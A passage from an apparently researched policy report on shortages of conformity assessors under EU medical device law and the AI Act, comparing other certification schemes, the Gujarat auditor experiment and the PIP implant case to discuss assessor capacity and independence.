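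The timing of manufacturers' applications is the best evidence that they waited for deadlines. The 2023 extension required them to apply by 26 May 2024. Total applications rose by 2,578 in the four months to February 2024, by 5,563 in the next four months, which included the deadline, and by 2,050 and 452 in the two four-month periods after that. Deadlines don't explain every surge, since the total rose by another 4,431 in the four months to June 2025 without a comparable deadline. Applications for diagnostics also peaked around a deadline, rising by 688 in the four months that included the May 2025 deadline, compared with 195 in the four months before and 221 in the four months after.

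Manufacturers may have been counting on another postponement, but some may have needed the time to collect clinical evidence, and others may have failed to find a notified body earlier. Companies that had prepared early saw slower competitors receive the same extra years, so after two or three extensions, waiting was a reasonable commercial decision.

The reasons notified bodies give for refusing MDR applications suggest that a shortage of staff is not the main problem. In February 2026, the most common reasons were that the device lay outside the body's designation (156 mentions) and that the application was incomplete (131). Insufficient resources came up only 30 times out of 524. The true number is higher, because a full body can discourage manufacturers from applying. But the 156 out-of-scope refusals show that some manufacturers were looking for a body with the right designation among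 more than 50 bodies.

By 2025 the notified bodies were cutting staff. Team-NB reports that they had 8% fewer conformity assessment employees and 21% fewer contractors, the first drop in more than ten years. Manufacturers filed about half as many applications in the year to October 2025 as in the year before. Many cases were probably waiting for answers from manufacturers that now had until 2027 or 2028 to provide them. If a shortage of assessors had been holding up the work, the bodies would have been unlikely to cut them. The bodies may need these people again when the deadlines approach.

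The evidence suggests that the main obstacle to certification changed over time. The EU first created the shortage by making all the bodies reapply while it increased their work. After the bodies expanded, slow or incomplete submissions became the larger obstacle. The extensions meant to solve the problem kept products on the market, but also prolonged the problem by letting manufacturers put off the work.

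### The proposed reform

In October 2024 the European Parliament called on the Commission to amend the regulations, and the Commission proposed a reform on 16 December 2025. Several parts would reduce the amount of certification work:

- Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews based on risk instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025).
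- Some devices, including reusable surgical instruments and some software, would move to lower risk classes. Baker McKenzie notes that devices in the lower class would no longer need a notified body.
- The bodies would have more freedom over how and how often they audit manufacturers.

If the reform's change for software released an AI-based app from third-party assessment under device law, the app would also fall outside the AI Act's product definition of high risk, which covers only products that need such assessment. This would happen even if medical devices stayed in Section A, but the same proposal would move them to Section B.

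Other parts concern the notified bodies. Joint assessment teams, made up of the national authority and experts chosen by the Commission and other member states, would help monitor the bodies as well as designate them. Manufacturers and their notified bodies would have a procedure for settling disputes. Micro and small manufacturers would pay reduced fees, and the Commission could set the level and structure of fees.

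Member states support the general aims, but the Council's report lists their doubts about almost all of these points. Several governments worry about the cost and staffing of the joint teams, which is a fair concern because the experts would have to come from authorities that also need them for designations. Some find the dispute procedure hard to operate as drafted. Several also fear that the fee reductions could endanger the finances of notified bodies, particularly small ones. The client figures support this fear. If about two thirds of a body's clients are micro or small enterprises, a discount for that group would affect most of its contracts and leave less money for hiring assessors, unless larger clients made up the difference.

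The proposal also depends on public money. According to the European Parliament's summary, the EU would need more resources for stronger oversight of notified bodies and for support from the European Medicines Agency. The Commission published an estimate of cost savings but no full impact assessment, reasoning that the main features of the system would stay the same.

Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) describes a separate draft implementing regulation on the quality management and procedures of notified bodies, which the Commission published four days before the main proposal. It might have an effect sooner than the main proposal because an implementing regulation doesn't have to pass through Parliament and Council as a law. If it makes notified bodies ask for the same things at the same stage, manufacturers can prepare one kind of file. This would address a cause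 of delay that more staff would not.

The main proposal is still going through the legislature. In June 2026 the Council had almost finished its first article-by-article reading but had not agreed a common position. Parliament was aiming at the time to vote early in 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the vote would take place in December. The two institutions must then agree on a single text, so manufacturers and notified bodies still have to plan for the existing rules.

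### What carries over to AI

The delay between designation and the first certificates is likely to recur under the AI Act. Device bodies typically needed well over a year after designation to issue their first MDR certificates, even though they knew the products and often the clients. An AI Act body designated in the summer of 2027 will have less than a year before the duties for biometric systems begin. An AI assessment may be shorter than a device assessment because it involves no clinical trials, but a first assessment under new rules is rarely quick.

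Incomplete submissions are also likely to be a problem for high-risk AI systems. Medical device makers have dealt with assessors for decades, and most of their submissions are still incomplete. Face recognition vendors are closer to diagnostics makers, most of whom needed an outside assessor for the first time under the IVDR. In February 2026, only five of the 19 bodies designated for diagnostics said that more than half of submissions were complete.

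Providers of AI systems also have reason to expect further delay, because the 2026 amendment has already postponed their duties once. The amendment does not require them to apply to a notified body or sign a contract by a given date to benefit from the postponement. A condition of that kind produced the surge of device applications in May 2024. If AI providers behave like device makers, many will apply in the last few months before their duties take effect.

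Notified bodies will still be finishing thousands of old device cases when manufacturers of new AI devices ask for an additional assessment. The extended deadlines under the MDR fall on 31 December 2027 and 31 December 2028, and the AI duties for products begin between them, on 2 August 2028. The AI specialists may be different people, but the same project managers, quality-system auditors and decision-makers will often work on both kinds of assessment.

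A major cause of the shortage in certification capacity was that the 2017 medical device regulations put an end date on every old certificate, so manufacturers had to recertify products that had been on sale for years. By contrast, the AI Act exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, so the first wave of AI assessments should be much smaller relative to the market. Designating assessment bodies may also be simpler under the AI Act, because the national authority decides and other states have a short period to object, whereas a joint team had to inspect every device body.

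In 2017, the device bodies already knew how to examine a hip implant. Standards existed for risk management and for testing materials, laboratories could run the tests, and the bodies employed people who had done the work many times. The regulations required them to do that work more thoroughly and document it better. For face recognition or a learning component in a lift, assessors still have to settle which tests are sufficient and what result is good enough, and money alone can't settle those questions. Device certification ran short of capacity even though its methods were ready, so the first AI assessments could take longer than its 13 to 18 months.

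## How other new certification schemes built up assessors

Medical device certifiers already had methods and staff when their rules changed. Other schemes had to find assessors for work that no authority had previously required, which makes them a closer comparison for face recognition under the AI Act. Four of these schemes, covering cybersecurity, defence contracting, product marking and data protection, rely on assessors approved by an authority. Two others cover audits of AI, for which no authority approves the auditors.

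### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for digital products such as routers, smart locks and operating systems. Parliament and Council adopted it on 23 October 2024. Like the AI Act, it uses notified bodies. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for biometric systems.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), most manufacturers may assess their own products. *On 11 June 2026, the CRA's Rules on Notified Bodies* (2026), part of cyberresilienceact.eu's independent guide to the law, describes the exceptions for "important" products. Makers of class II products, such as firewalls, must use an outside assessor. Makers of class I products, such as password managers, must also use one unless they fully apply harmonised standards or a cybersecurity certification scheme. The AI Act has a similar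 rule for biometrics, so demand for assessors under both laws depends on when the standards arrive.

Article 35 of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Notification of conformity assessment bodies*, requires member states to "strive to ensure" that the EU has a sufficient number of notified bodies by 11 December 2026. The article doesn't specify a number, and a state that tries but fails has arguably still complied. The NANDO database listed no notified body under the Act when cyberresilienceact.eu last checked it on 8 September 2026.

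The law had been adopted more than 22 months earlier, but member states had been able to notify bodies for only three months, because the rules on notified bodies began to apply on 11 June 2026. Still, the people preparing the scheme had expected faster progress. European Accreditation's *Workshop on the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which announced an event in March 2026, anticipated that enough bodies would be "available and operational before December 2026".

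The EU tried to attract and prepare assessors. The European Commission invited organisations interested in becoming notified bodies to a workshop in April 2026, according to its *Invitation to Participate in a Workshop*. In June, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published guidance on the technical competence these bodies need, according to CADE's *ENISA outlines competence requirements for Cyber Resilience Act notified bodies*. By then the rules were already taking effect, and an accreditation body that wanted to base its programme on the guidance had six months until the target date. The first supporting standard appeared on 18 November, 23 days before the target date, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

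Cybersecurity started from a better position than AI because laboratories have tested the security of connected devices for years. Several assessors of radio equipment have also announced that they are preparing for the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act gives assessors more time to prepare, with 28 months between the start of the notified-body rules and the first duties, compared with 18 under the Cyber Resilience Act. But assessors under the two laws will compete for security specialists, since firewall makers and face recognition vendors may both want certificates by mid-December 2027.

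### CMMC

The US Department of Defense uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors protect sensitive government information. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit arm of the US Congress, is rare in counting individual assessors as well as the firms that employ them.

In 2019 the US Department of Defense's inspector general found that contractors were inconsistently following the security rules that already applied to them. That December, Congress ordered the department to develop a framework for improving contractors' security. The first assessor firm was authorised about a year and a half later, in mid-2021, but could not yet issue CMMC certificates. Small businesses, roughly three quarters of the contractors, objected to the scheme's cost and complexity. The department announced a simpler version in November 2021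 but did not complete the rule establishing it until October 2024, almost five years after the law.

Under the simpler version, contractors with sensitive defence information have to show an outside assessor every three years that they meet 110 security requirements. A company that wants to become an assessor must first pass an assessment of its own systems by a government centre. The centre also assesses contractors that handle the most critical information, so it has to divide its staff between the two tasks.

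In December 2025 the CMMC scheme had 92 authorised assessor firms. Another 14 had passed the government's assessment but were not yet authorised, and 14 more were waiting to be assessed. By May 2026 the number of authorised firms had reached 103 (Host, 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*). The Pentagon expected roughly 80,000 contractors to need an outside assessment, or almost 780 for each firm.

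The number of assessors is more worrying. According to GAO, there were 633 certified assessors in December 2025, of whom 290 were qualified to lead an assessment. If 80,000 contractors spread their assessments evenly over three years, each lead assessor would have to lead 92 a year, or almost two a week. Lead assessors need at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing, so a training course can't produce them quickly. Authorising more firms would mostly have made the firms compete for the same people.

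Some of the recorded capacity may not have existed. The department's inspector general concluded in 2025 that the department had not properly ensured that assessor firms met all the conditions before they were authorised, according to *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third Party Organizations* (2025) recommended that, within 30 days, the scheme's accreditation body verify the employment status of the certified assessors and quality control leads at every firm it had already authorised. If an expert changes jobs and nobody updates the records, the firm appears able to do work that it can't.

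The department had no plan for a shortage of assessors. Its officials told GAO that the capacity of private assessors was outside their control and that they could manage the risk by waiving the requirement. GAO objected that waivers would not create assessors and, if frequent, could defeat the purpose of the scheme. Under the department's own policy, waivers were also inappropriate for work that only security-cleared contractors may do, so subcontractors on those projects would still need certificates even if assessors were scarce. In March 2026 the department agreed to assess such outside factors and plan for them.

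Four months later the Pentagon suspended the requirement for outside assessments, which was due to take effect on 10 November 2026. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the department blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" and said the scheme was driving innovative companies out of defence work. In 2021 the department had estimated that an assessment would cost between about $4,000 and $118,000, depending on its type. Contractors now assess themselves again, with some checks by the government.

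The official explanation did not mention a shortage of assessors, but executives at IT service companies said in *CMMC* (Alspach, 2026) that there were not nearly enough for the contractors expected to need them. Contractors weren't ready either. In a 2025 survey by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, only 1% felt fully prepared. A consultant interviewed by Host estimated that about 1% of the 100,000 companies that needed a certificate had one.

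If that estimate is right, about 1,000 companies had certificates in May 2026, or roughly ten for each assessor firm and three or four for each lead assessor. The assessors could probably have certified far more, so up to then contractors' lack of preparation may have limited certification more than the shortage of assessors did. But the experts in Host's article described long waits, and an assessor firm can be booked up for months before the resulting certificates appear in the totals. The shortage of lead assessors would have become much more serious if most contractors had applied before the November deadline.

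The suspension left assessor firms with costs and no assured clients. Eric Rockwell, who runs one of them, told Alspach that building it had taken a "huge investment" that might not pay off. Rockwell also said that contractors had falsely reported perfect scores in past self-assessments. He has a commercial interest in outside assessments, but Poireault (2026) reported in August, in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, that some contractors were also questioning their own scores, which were at a record high.

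The department received more than 1,100 responses to its review of the scheme, and more than half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many responses came from companies that would have had to pay for an assessment, so this majority is better evidence about cost than about security. In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term steps for reform, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

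### The UKCA mark

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom created its own product mark, UKCA, to replace the CE mark in Great Britain. The scheme had authorised assessors from its first day, 1 January 2021, because the notified bodies based in the UK became "approved bodies" for the products they already assessed. They could also keep their methods, since British product rules were still almost the same as the EU's.

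The gap appeared because the number of clients was about to rise sharply. A manufacturer with a certificate from a German notified body would now need a British one as well, even if the product had not changed. British laboratories had never needed enough capacity for every product on the British market, because certificates from any EU country had been valid there. The construction industry warned that Britain had little or no capacity to test some products, including certain radiators and sealants.

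The government responded by continuing to accept the CE mark. Recognition was supposed to end on 1 January 2022, but the government moved the date to 1 January 2023 and then to the end of 2024. In August 2023 it announced that recognition would continue indefinitely for most products. It had also allowed manufacturers to use earlier assessments by EU bodies as a basis for UKCA marking. Products stayed on sale, but most manufacturers with a CE mark no longer needed a British assessor, and approved bodies that had expanded for UKCA work lost much of the business they had expected.

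The British government retreated mainly to spare companies the cost of a second certificate, and only partly because it lacked assessors. Britain could accept certificates that a larger system was already issuing under nearly identical rules. The EU can't do the same for AI, because no other country has a stock of face recognition certificates that it could accept in place of its own.

### Certification under the GDPR

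The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law adopted in April 2016, provides for certificates showing that a company complies with it when handling personal data. Luxembourg's data protection authority adopted the first national certification scheme in May 2022 and accredited the first certifier for it later that year, about six and a half years after the GDPR was adopted.

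Much of the delay happened because each step depended on the previous one. The data protection authorities first had to agree on accreditation requirements to add to ISO/IEC 17065, the general standard for product certifiers. Their joint board completed its guidance on certification and accreditation in June 2019, three years after the law was passed. The organisation behind each scheme then had to write criteria for a good data-handling process, and an authority had to approve them. A certifier could show that it was competent to apply the criteria only after they had been approved.

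There was little urgency to fill the gap in GDPR certification, because certification is voluntary and the gap kept no products off the market. Millions of companies process personal data and may apply. A certificate lasts at most three years and does not reduce the holder's legal responsibility, although an authority may take it into account when it sets a fine. GDPR certification has remained a niche service.

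Vendors of face recognition systems for stadiums need a certificate as long as the AI standards are missing. This gives assessors a stronger reason to enter that market, so six and a half years would be a poor forecast for the AI Act. The order of the steps is more relevant, because accreditation bodies also have to supplement ISO/IEC 17065 for assessors of biometric systems.

### New York City's hiring-tool audits

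New York City's Local Law 144, passed in late 2021, covers a kind of software that the AI Act leaves to internal control. Employers that use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The city postponed enforcement twice and began it on 5 July 2023.

The city does not license auditors or keep a register of them, so there was no approval procedure to wait for, and there is no official count. The calculation at the centre of the audit was also familiar. For each group of applicants, the auditor works out an impact ratio:

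*impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most frequently selected group*

If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Labour economists and occupational psychologists had calculated such ratios in discrimination cases for decades, so New York could draw on existing specialists.

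Very few employers published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the tool. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. They may not use such a tool, or may have decided that their recruiters rely on it too little for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, and the researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this problem.

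Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law, including auditors. The interviewees disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor and which tools the law covers. Auditors also had trouble getting data, often because the employer had hired them but the tool's vendor held the records. The law defined the ratio but left auditors and their clients to work out much of the rest. The researchers concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime.

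Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. An employer that expects no inspection has little reason to pay for an audit, particularly one that might give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

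New York's experience therefore provides little evidence of how many AI auditors a city or a continent can train, because employers never created enough demand to test this. It does show that when a legislature doesn't require auditors to be authorised, the market opens quickly, but clients can't easily tell what a competent audit looks like.

### Outside auditors for six AI companies

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the US government's AI task force to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

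That leaves four weeks to hire an auditor, whereas CMMC and the GDPR took years to authorise one. Four weeks can be enough because the companies only have to sign a contract. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The published list of commitments also sets no qualifications for auditors. Because the companies will hire auditors before their minimum standards are due, the first auditors may begin without settled criteria.

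This work and the assessments under the AI Act draw partly on the same experts. The planned controls are meant to monitor whether models behave as their developers intend (alignment) and to prevent them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Checking these controls takes people who can test the behaviour of large models and people who understand security. A European notified body needs both for products that contain generative or agentic AI. It also needs biometrics specialists for a stadium camera system and clinical knowledge for stroke software, and an auditor of a general-purpose model is unlikely to have either kind of expertise.

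Even six clients could matter because the European pool is small. If each company's auditor employs ten specialists on the work for 1,500 hours a year each, those 60 people could otherwise complete 300 assessments of 300 hours. The loss to Europe would be much smaller than that, because not all of them would have worked for a notified body and some will be accountants or lawyers. The effect on pay could be larger, because a leading AI company can easily outbid a certifier that charges a camera vendor €150 an hour. In a few years, the loss of staff may partly reverse as people who have learned to audit AI at these companies look for other employers.

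### What separates fast schemes from slow ones

| Scheme | From law to first authorised assessor | Assessors and clients | Response to the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | None after 22 months | No notified bodies on 8 September 2026; number of clients unknown | Workshops and guidance on competence | Open; main duties begin in December 2027 |
| CMMC | About 18 months, but almost five years to the final rule | 103 firms for about 80,000 contractors in May 2026 | Waivers, then suspension | Contractors assess themselves again |
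| UKCA | No wait; existing bodies carried over | Total unknown; many new clients expected from the EU system | Longer recognition of the CE mark | UKCA optional for most products |
| GDPR certification | About six and a half years | First certifier in 2022; certification voluntary | No emergency measure needed | A niche service |
| New York City | No authorisation required | Number of auditors unknown; 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit | Two delays to enforcement | Few public audits |
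| Six US AI companies | No authorisation required | Six clients | No gap measured yet | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

These six cases are too few and too different to give an average waiting time for the AI Act, but they can at least show which explanations don't hold in every case. They come from three jurisdictions, two are voluntary, and one is a few days old. Three have no authorised assessors: New York City and the six companies don't use them, and the Cyber Resilience Act had none by September 2026.

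An existing profession helps a scheme start quickly, but it is of limited use until an authority has decided what its members should check. Britain kept its product assessors, New York had labour economists, and CMMC could recruit people with long careers in security and auditing. Europe also had plenty of privacy lawyers and IT auditors in 2016, but GDPR certification still took more than six years to begin.

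CMMC had clear test methods, the main thing the GDPR lacked. The department had required contractors to meet the 110 security requirements since 2016, long before assessors had to verify them. Clear methods made it possible to train assessors but did not produce enough of them. Methods also change. The US standards agency revised the requirements in May 2024, and CMMC still used the older version almost two years later. The organisations that train CMMC assessors told GAO that updating courses and exams could take up to a year after the rules are final. AI assessors may face the same delay twice, once when the missing standards appear and again if the committee soon replaces a hurried first version.

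Making assessment compulsory by law does not guarantee demand for assessors. In both CMMC and UKCA, the government withdrew or suspended the requirement after assessors had spent money preparing for it. A testing company deciding in December 2026 whether to hire face recognition specialists has reason to hesitate, given these examples, the AI Act's own postponement, and the chance that finished standards will let vendors avoid a notified body. If testing companies wait for certainty, Europe will have fewer assessors on the starting date, and governments will have a better reason to postpone again. A public commitment to pay for a minimum number of early assessments would reduce that risk more directly than another deadline.

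Phased start dates give schemes time to build up assessors, but the number of authorised CMMC firms grew only modestly. Contractors could assess themselves in the scheme's first year, which began in November 2025. Between December and May, the number of authorised firms rose by 11. At that pace, there would have been about 115 by the time outside assessments were due to become compulsory.

Phasing in duties helps most when it starts with the clients for whom assessors already exist. The AI Act instead applies its duties first to biometric systems, which have no notified bodies from an older product law, and only later to lifts, toys and medical devices, which do.

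## Whether assessors paid by their clients stay independent

A vendor that needs a certificate for its face recognition system chooses a notified body and pays it an agreed price. If that body refuses the certificate, the vendor may apply to another body. The people whom the system might wrongly flag are not party to the contract.

The vendor also learns within months whether an assessor is strict, and it can tell other vendors. The public may discover only years later that a certified system fails more often for one group of people. By then it is hard to tell whether the assessor was careless or the vendor changed the system after the assessment.

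### What a refusal costs the assessor

In the earlier illustration, a certified client brings another 360 hours of work in the four years after its first assessment. A notified body that refuses the certificate loses that work, or €54,000 at €150 an hour. Most of that is lost profit, because the body still has to pay its experts' salaries. Certifying a bad system costs the body money only if somebody traces a failure back to the assessment. If the chance of that is 5%, leniency would be the worse financial choice only if the resulting loss exceeded about €1.1 million.

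A shortage of assessors should make them more honest in this respect. If another vendor is waiting, a refusal costs the body almost nothing, because it can sell the 360 hours to that vendor instead. The vendor's threat to leave is also weaker when every other body has a queue.

A queue of clients gives a certification body reason to rush. If it charges a fixed price per case, it earns more by finishing early, because it can spend the time saved on the next case. It also has reason to serve large clients first, since losing a client with five certified products would hurt even a body with a queue. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite evidence of this kind from credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more where the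 company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

A shortage of notified bodies also weakens supervision. An authority will hesitate to suspend the only body authorised for emotion recognition, because no new emotion recognition product that needs a notified body could then reach the market. If there were 50 such bodies, the clients of a suspended one could go elsewhere.

### The Gujarat experiment

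Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court ruling requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor. The scheme had strict rules on paper: audit teams needed specified qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report.

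The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, about half of them, chosen at random, came under a new system:

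- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

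The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of those plants without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. The colleges found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, at 75 to 100% of the permitted value, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%.

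In Gujarat, 9 of 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second. These firms reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come from selecting better auditors. This matters for Europe, where replacing lenient assessors would be difficult.

The evidence on pollution is less firm. About six months after the last audits, emissions at the plants under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre with which the four economists are affiliated, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came mainly from lower water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison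 group also contributed. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Two results give some indication. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors whose work had recently been rechecked became more accurate even at plants under the old system. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still report inaccurately. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract business despite the checks. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, even an assigned auditor would be tempted to skip it.

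Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 but needed the court's consent, which came in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random, and plants have paid a fixed fee. 3ie, which supported the experiment, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the regulator had still not introduced on-site repeat checks. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests the cause was a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The state left out the part that required the most additional expert time, so the 80% reduction is not evidence for the version it adopted.

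### What may not transfer to AI

Pollution has numerical limits, and a second team can check an assessor's reading by measuring the same chimney. Two assessors could honestly disagree about whether a hospital product's training data are representative, because no standard sets how much variation is enough. Repeat checks would work best for measurable results, such as a face recognition system's false match rate. These might even be easier to check than pollution, because a stored copy of a model stays the same while a factory's emissions vary from day to day.

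Gujarat's auditors were also unusually dishonest before the reform. European notified bodies work under accreditation and public supervision, and nobody has measured how often they approve products that should fail. The reform could achieve less in Europe because there may be less false reporting to remove.

A small AI notified body may also give an authority fewer results to check than a Gujarat auditor did. The auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measured several pollutants, which gave the colleges many readings to compare. A small notified body might complete ten assessments a year. If each assessment had a 20% chance of being repeated by the authority, a body that cut corners in three of them would have a 49% chance of having at least one of those three checked (1 − 0.8³). To deter this, the authority would need to check more cases or impose heavier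 penalties.

Random assignment is also harder when an assessor needs weeks to learn how a product works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such markets. Random assignment requires several bodies with the right codes and free staff, and Europe may not have enough of them for biometrics in 2027.

### What TÜV Rheinland missed

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), whose breast implants caused a scandal in 2010, hired the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. TÜV examined the design documents and audited the quality system, using its French sister company as a subcontractor. In court, TÜV argued that it had carried out 13 audits, 11.5 months apart on average. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid its unauthorised gel before they arrived.

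PIP had not hidden a discrepancy in its purchase records. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), an appeal court's summary of its rulings, reports that the amount of gel PIP bought from the only authorised supplier clearly did not match the number of implants it made. PIP bought none in 2004. A ruling by the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil cases, records an appeal court's finding that the fraud began in late 2002 and that TÜV should have noticed the mismatch at an audit in November 2004. The fraud continued until 2010.

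The auditors did find other faults. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a separate ruling from the same day, mentions serious and recurring deviations in sterilisation, safety monitoring and complaint handling. The subcontractor's auditors played these down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate, while their company grew steadily closer to the manufacturer.

TÜV's appeal lists some of the facts the lower court had relied on. Two auditors had taken part in audits while handling the financial side of the certification, and PIP had received a 31% discount on a training course that an auditor attended. TÜV replied that these facts did not prove a lack of independence and mostly dated from after 2006.

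PIP deliberately deceived its auditors, and the courts based liability mainly on missed warning signs, so the case does not prove that the auditors were lenient because PIP paid them. But the auditors grew closer to their client, which is consistent with the incentive problem and can happen without bribery.

An assessor of AI systems could compare quantities in a similar way. If a vendor has licensed 200,000 face images but reports training on two million, the assessor should ask where the rest came from. After the scandal, the EU also required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but not unannounced ones.

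### Who pays when the assessor fails

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had PIP implants fitted in 2008 and later removed. She sued TÜV for €40,000, and a German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what duties the notified body had. In its summary of the case, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the EU court explained that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The court added that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.

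French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. The Cour de cassation overturned that reversal in 2018 and sent the case to the Cour d'appel de Paris, which found TÜV partly liable in 2021. TÜV's lawyer objected that the Paris ruling contradicted both the EU judgment and a ruling by the appeal court in Versailles four months earlier, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*.

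In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control and vigilance, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. The court sent some points back, partly because of contradictions over when the failures began. It also held that PIP had bought too little gel, that this was a warning sign that justified an unannounced visit, and that people outside the EU could claim compensation.

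Liability payments can be large. In 2021 the court in Aix-en-Provence admitted 13,456 claimants and confirmed a provisional payment of €3,000 for each, or about €40 million. One such case would bankrupt a small laboratory unless its insurance covered it. But the final ruling on liability came more than 20 years after the fraud began, by which time many of the people who had decided to keep certifying PIP would have changed jobs or retired.

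The AI Act gives injured people no direct claim against a notified body, so national law will probably decide these cases too. Proving the damage may be harder than it was for implants, because someone wrongly flagged by a camera may never learn which system made the match or who certified it.

### Independence rules and the supply of experts

Read literally, the independence conditions in Article 31 of the AI Act bar a company directly involved in developing any high-risk AI system from being a notified body, even to assess other companies' systems of a different kind. On that reading, a firm that builds CV-sorting software could not set up a laboratory within the same company to assess face recognition systems.

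The ban on conflicting consultancy also excludes many of the people who know both the AI Act and machine learning, because they earn their living by preparing vendors for assessment. Remaining a consultancy is commercially safer for their firms than becoming a notified body, which would require them to give up that work, take out insurance and wait for designation. In biometrics, they might then lose their new clients when the standards are finished and vendors can assess themselves.

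Subcontracting does not remove the need for independent assessors, because Article 33 of the EU AI Act holds subcontractors to the same requirements as the notified body. A consultant who is too close to the industry to be a notified body is usually also too close to work for one. The notified body also remains fully responsible for its subcontractors' work and needs the provider's consent to use them. University researchers who do not develop commercial systems are a more promising source of assessors, if they have no financial ties to the vendors.

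A strict reading of the consultancy ban could also slow assessments. Incomplete files are a major cause of delay for medical devices, and a short conversation before the application could prevent many of these delays. EU guidance on those devices allows notified bodies to explain what they expect, as long as they do not design the solution for the client. Assessors of AI need the same freedom to tell a vendor, as part of an assessment, that its test data lack older people, though choosing new data for the vendor would be consultancy.

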